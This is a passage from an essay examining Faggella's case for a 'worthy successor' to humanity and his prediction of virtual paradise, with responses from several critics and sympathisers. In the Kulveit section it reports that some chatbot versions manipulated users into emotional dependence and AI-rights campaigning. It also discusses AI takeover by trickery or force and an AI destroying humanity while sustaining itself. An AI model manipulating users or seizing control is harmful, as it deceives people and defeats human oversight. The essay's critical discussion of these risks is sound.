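Faggella does not expect the computers running a virtual paradise to stay on for long. He told Koetsier that some people, perhaps including him, might first connect their brains to machines, with his data feeding "the great system" like everyone else's. The successor would then provide simulated bliss as charity, for as long as it could spare the hardware. Faggella suspects that humanity must fade because, in his view, everything before us has.

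That last reason is weak, because new forms of life have often flourished without replacing the old ones. Bacteria are far older than animals and still outnumber them, and there are more than thirty thousand species of fish. Faggella could say that the old forms lost their influence, as fish did, but that is very different from disappearing.

The timing of the end also matters more than his cheerful description suggests. Six hours is very little time for the successor, but an interruption after three would take half a trillion years of life from each person. Philosophers also disagree about whether an uploaded mind is the original person or only a copy. If it is a copy, Faggella would die as usual, and someone else with his memories would enjoy the paradise.

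A successor might not preserve paradise, even though doing so would take few resources. Humans could often spare an anthill by moving a road a few metres, but we seldom bother, because the ants' lives count for almost nothing in our plans. The ten billion would be safe only if the successor cared about them. Faggella plainly hopes it would be kind to humans, but the written definition that Sutner quotes does not include this. He would give up little by adding it, and people could then reasonably expect the kindness he now treats as charity.

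### The case for virtual lives

In his 2019 paper *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy considers a problem in AI safety, which is how a very powerful AI could act on human values when people disagree about them. If one person wants a quiet religious village and another wants a busy city, a single plan that combines their wishes will disappoint at least one of them. With billions of people, the AI would have to make far more compromises. As a possible solution, Yampolskiy suggests giving each person a simulated world, so that the AI has to satisfy only one set of values in each.

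The proposal assumes that AI can already learn what each person values, which is a hard problem. It also leaves everyone dependent on the substrate, so the argument from power fully applies to it. But it gives virtual worlds a purpose that Faggella's contrast leaves out. A person might enter one to live by their own principles without forcing them on anyone else, which is different from wanting to be drugged. Yampolskiy also thinks that only human survival matters, so on his view a future of safe and satisfied people needs no greater mind to justify it.

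Chalmers defends virtual lives on different grounds, arguing in his 2022 book *Reality+* that virtual objects are real digital objects. A virtual tree, for example, is a pattern of data in a computer that can affect other objects and users. He also argues that Nozick's experience machine is a poor guide to virtual reality because its users follow a script, while people in an ordinary virtual world make real choices. They can build things, keep or break promises, and make friends with other people who are really there. Chalmers grants that today's virtual worlds lack much that matters, including full use of the body, but he thinks life in a future one could be as valuable as life outside.

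If he is right, living in a virtual world does not by itself make anyone a lotus eater. A mathematician can really prove a theorem there, and a teacher can really teach someone. Faggella can accept this, since he wants to work in a castle himself. His objection would apply to people who only want the feeling of proving a theorem.

Chalmers's defence is difficult to combine with Yampolskiy's, because much of what Chalmers values in virtual life involves other people, while a personal universe is built around one person's wishes. Its owner could fill it with generated friends who feel nothing, but then the friendship would go only one way. If the friends could feel, they would have wishes of their own, and the owner would again have to live with people who disagreed.

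## What have critics and sympathisers said about his view?

Nearly everyone who has responded to Faggella has addressed his hope for a successor, and very few have discussed his prediction about virtual worlds. He published the prediction mostly on Emerj, for business readers, whereas journalists attended two symposia in 2025 where he discussed what should come after humanity.

### The two symposia

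Faggella held the first symposium in June 2025, in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Tangermann, in *Perchance to Dream*, repeats Faggella's LinkedIn description of the guests as founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". Faggella said people at the big laboratories know AGI is likely to end humanity but do not talk about it.

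Wired's report on the party described three talks. The writer Ginevra Davis doubted that anyone could translate human values into a machine. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned against building advanced AI before we understand consciousness. Faggella then said that a worthy successor must have consciousness and "autopoiesis", by which he meant the ability to evolve and produce new kinds of experience. His short written definition does not require consciousness. He also told Wired that his group was, if anything, in favour of slowing AI down.

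The second symposium took place that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. Faggella told them that they could tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions", and they applauded loudly.

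Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, disagreed with Faggella from the stage. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. But the two men could support the same policies for years, since Faggella also wants AI to keep largely serving humans for a while.

Some of the guests went further than their host. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, reasoning that the machines had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Faggella's standard rules out the researcher's view because it requires a successor to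 be conscious, and a machine can learn from human writing without being conscious.

Samuel thinks these ideas are already highly influential. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, that the people who believe humans should get out of AI's way are few but hold very influential positions. The guest list suggests that some people close to the technology take this belief seriously, though an invited audience can't show how common it is.

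### Valuable to whom?

Samuel's main objection is that value is always value to someone. She argues that "we're valuable to us" and that there is no cosmic vantage point from which a successor could outrank us.

Samuel does not want to keep humanity exactly as it is. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* urges people to "remain profoundly human", which she finds inadequate because humans have always changed. Even the shape of our jaws changed when we took up farming. She calls for a new humanism for deciding which changes to embrace and which to refuse.

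Faggella could reply that a conscious successor would be someone too, and that its life would matter to it. This is fair, but it only gives the successor a claim alongside ours. He needs the successor's claim to be stronger, which requires the common scale that Samuel says does not exist.

Samuel's political objection fits Faggella less well. She links successionism to technology billionaires who want to escape democratic government by founding space colonies or privately run cities, whereas Faggella has called for treaties and stronger international bodies. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, she also traced successionism to old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence, and warned against worshipping AI. But religious origins do not make an idea false. Faggella also says that an AI must prove worthy before it takes over, a test that worshippers do not usually apply to their god.

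### Preferring one's own kind

Other opponents concede much more to Faggella, accepting that the view that only biological humans have value would be hard to justify and that a machine might be better than us. They still refuse to be replaced, because they prefer their own kind. Hardly anyone would agree to have their family sterilised so that kinder, cleverer and happier strangers could take its place, and people can refuse this without claiming that their relatives are better.

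This preference allows for change. Our ancestors became human gradually, and each generation raised the next. Suppose instead that a troop of apes had kept llamas for meat, and the llamas had grown wise and good, peacefully sterilised the apes and inherited the planet. The llamas might well have run it better, but the apes would still have had a reason to object.

Faggella's evolutionary argument relies on a weak comparison. He asks us to welcome a successor as the fish might have welcomed us, had they understood. But the fish that came ashore were our ancestors, and an AI built in a data centre would not be our descendant in that sense. Faggella's best response would be to widen the idea of a descendant. Parents love adopted children, and some people might come to love an artificial mind in the same way, though they would presumably want to know what it was like first.

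He could also point out that people resist other inborn preferences, such as the urge to hurt anyone who opposes them. An instinct needs further defence before it can guide policy. The preference for one's own family has such a defence, because most people endorse it after thinking it over, and a world without it would be colder. This preference gives us a good reason not to hand everything over to other minds, though it does not entitle us to mistreat them.

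One proposed compromise would give people who want ordinary human lives everything within a billion light years and leave the rest to posthuman minds. Faggella would lose little by accepting, since most of the reachable universe is further away than that. But the compromise would not satisfy people who object to cruelty towards artificial minds, because they would object to it at any distance. It would also require people alive today to put the nearby region at risk, because the posthuman minds would start out on Earth.

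### Why might the idea spread?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that successionism may become popular for reasons that have nothing to do with its truth. Many people who build advanced AI know the argument that minds far more powerful than ours would probably not stay under our control, yet they carry on building and want to think of themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete also saddens people. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve this discomfort to spread, and successionism relieves it very effectively because it presents the builder as a hero and the loss of humanity as progress.

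Kulveit quotes Faggella's remark that "dumb apes forever" would be "a dumbass ending for earth life" as an example of belittling humanity so that its end seems less sad. He also quotes Faggella imagining a being "above man as man is above rodents", to show how people raise the standing of AI.

The theory fits an engineer at an AI company better than it fits Faggella. He does not build AI systems, and he tells audiences that they may have only two or three years, which offers little comfort. One reader of the essay doubted that successionists had ever felt the sadness that their belief is supposed to relieve. Another called it bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and said that one could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about those people. Faggella cannot fairly object to this kind of explanation,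 since he uses it to account for the silence of business executives.

Kulveit's direct arguments, in an appendix, are more useful. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some handover might one day be good, then acting as if they had shown that the handovers likely to happen soon are good. Faggella mostly avoids this mistake, because he thinks the first strong AI would probably make a poor successor.

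He has no such answer to Kulveit's point about consent. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so Kulveit expects that a handover would require force or trickery. AI may already be capable of the trickery. Kulveit notes that some versions of ChatGPT persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, though these versions had made no obvious progress in moral philosophy. So if people one day gladly hand power to an AI, that will be weak evidence that it is worthy.

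### Potentia and the charge of misanthropy

Faggella's word for what should grow, "potentia", has also drawn criticism. People who look for a single source of value often choose a scientific term such as complexity, but maximising it tends to produce results they don't want. On one standard mathematical measure, a string of random digits is maximally complex, yet nobody wants a universe full of random noise. A critic writing in 2026 suspects that Faggella avoids this problem only by inventing a word too vague to test.

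A commenter who admires *The Trajectory* replied, offering only a personal reading, that potentia means life growing richer while respecting individuals, and was never a quantity to maximise. On this reading, the Worthy Successor interviews are about what kind of process should shape the future, and don't assume that AI will replace us. That describes the series well, since its guests disagree about nearly everything. But it makes Faggella's own view sound milder than it is, because he expects humanity to fade.

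Shapiro says he once believed humanity was a stepping stone to machine life, but he now describes Faggella's view as a divine mandate or a Platonic ideal. This description misreads potentia, because Plato's ideals exist apart from the physical world, while potentia consists of powers that actual creatures have.

Like Faggella, Shapiro expects machines to surpass humans in every ability that matters, because no law of physics makes the human body the limit of intelligence. But he doesn't think this means machines will replace us. He argues that humans put their own survival first, so no investor will fund a substitute for humanity. He also thinks people may use superhuman AI to perfect the human form, becoming as healthy and beautiful as gods while remaining human.

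Shapiro's argument about investors is weak, because a company can sell a machine that does one job better than people, and then another, without asking anyone to pay for the end of humanity. Shapiro considers such a gradual takeover and says only that he is not convinced. His second argument is better, because it describes a future that Faggella tends to pass over.

Shapiro also calls Faggella's outlook misanthropic, and says it works only if humanity is inferior, unworthy and irredeemable. Faggella's remark about dumb apes lends the charge some support. But his view requires only that humanity is inferior, in the sense that greater minds are possible. He can hope for those minds to surpass us without despising people, and he also hopes for a kind ending for those now living and writes warmly about wine with friends.

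### What his guests would change

Faggella's more sympathetic guests share his interest in the very long run, and each would alter his idea in a different place.

In an interview that The Trajectory released in November 2025, Joe Carlsmith says the successor should be our own civilisation, made wiser with AI as a tool, rather than a replacement. But he does not see AI systems only as tools. In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, he argues for treating artificial minds decently even when their values differ from ours.

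His version answers Kulveit's worry about consent, because people would take part in every step. It also lets humanity postpone the question Faggella finds most urgent. A wiser civilisation could eventually decide whether to hand over to greater minds. Faggella would probably reply that we may not have time to become wise, because biological and political progress is slower than progress in AI.

Joscha Bach would change the test of worthiness. His episode of The Trajectory is called "Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games", and he explains the phrase in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*. A cancer plays a shorter game than the body it lives in, because it harms the body as it grows and usually dies with it. Bach instead wants to build agents that hold off disorder for as long as possible, "by doing interesting stuff", and he does not insist that they be human. The Inside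 View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI* includes a discussion of caring equally about actual children and "mindchildren", the artificial minds we create.

Bach's test rejects the careless AI that Faggella fears, which spreads quickly and achieves nothing, but it protects humans less well than it first appears to. Bach mentions an exception, a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils that outlives its hosts by passing from one animal to another. Similarly, an AI that could maintain its own power stations could play a very long game after destroying us. The test also depends heavily on the word "interesting", because a machine might last for a trillion years without doing anything that it or anyone else would enjoy.

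Benjamin Bratton's view of the human challenges the idea of a handover. The blog (Roughly) Daily carries part of a piece from the magazine *Noema* that describes his view that technology and culture continually remake the human. Like Faggella, he does not treat our present form as sacred. But if humans and their machines have always shaped each other, there may never be a day when machines take over from us. Samuel starts from nearly the same observation about human change and concludes that we should choose our changes carefully. Bratton's view is also limited, because the eight billion people now alive can still die even if "human" has no fixed meaning.

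### The few replies about virtual paradise

All of these guests and named critics were addressing what should succeed humanity. So was Lanier, although he helped popularise the term "virtual reality". Koetsier discussed simulated bliss with Faggella, but as an interviewer. Yampolskiy and Chalmers defend virtual lives for their own reasons and were not replying to Faggella.

The critic of potentia comes closest to an answer, with a story about a forest. A stranger tells a walker that plastic plants and drones could provide more greenness and birdsong than the real thing. The walker says she likes real plants, which grow, smell good and have insects living in them. The stranger offers to add all that and calls her backward for hesitating. The critic is parodying successionism, but the story fits virtual paradise even better, since Faggella expects to give up real woods for generated ones.

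Defenders of improvement can reasonably reply that today's woods in the eastern United States are a poor standard, because loggers cut down nearly all the old forest, and that a designed forest with giant trees and no mosquitoes might be wonderful. This argument is stronger for a designed forest of living trees than for a simulated one, where the walker would be looking at a very good picture with no other living thing present.

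The critic also anticipates Faggella's argument that people who try the better experience will keep choosing it. Someone forcibly given fentanyl might keep choosing it too, the critic replies, but that would not show that fentanyl was good for them. This is a sound objection to judging a life by what people choose, but it doesn't refute his prediction, because addicts do return to the drug. The critic also agrees with Faggella about lotus eaters, since neither thinks that a satisfied user must be living well.

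They disagree about what would be better. In an essay called "Muses, not Sirens", Faggella advises men to use AI girlfriends as muses, whose affection they would try to earn by concentrating and working harder. He has said that he often discusses the subject with his fiancée, who helped him write the essay, and that he suspects his own relationship will be at risk in the coming decade. The critic complains that he ignores women and reduces love to its effect on productivity. The complaint is fair, and it exposes a weakness in the contrast between lotus eaters and world eaters. Faggella judges a virtual romance by whether it makes a man work harder or keeps him idle, which leaves no place for a person who simply loves someone.
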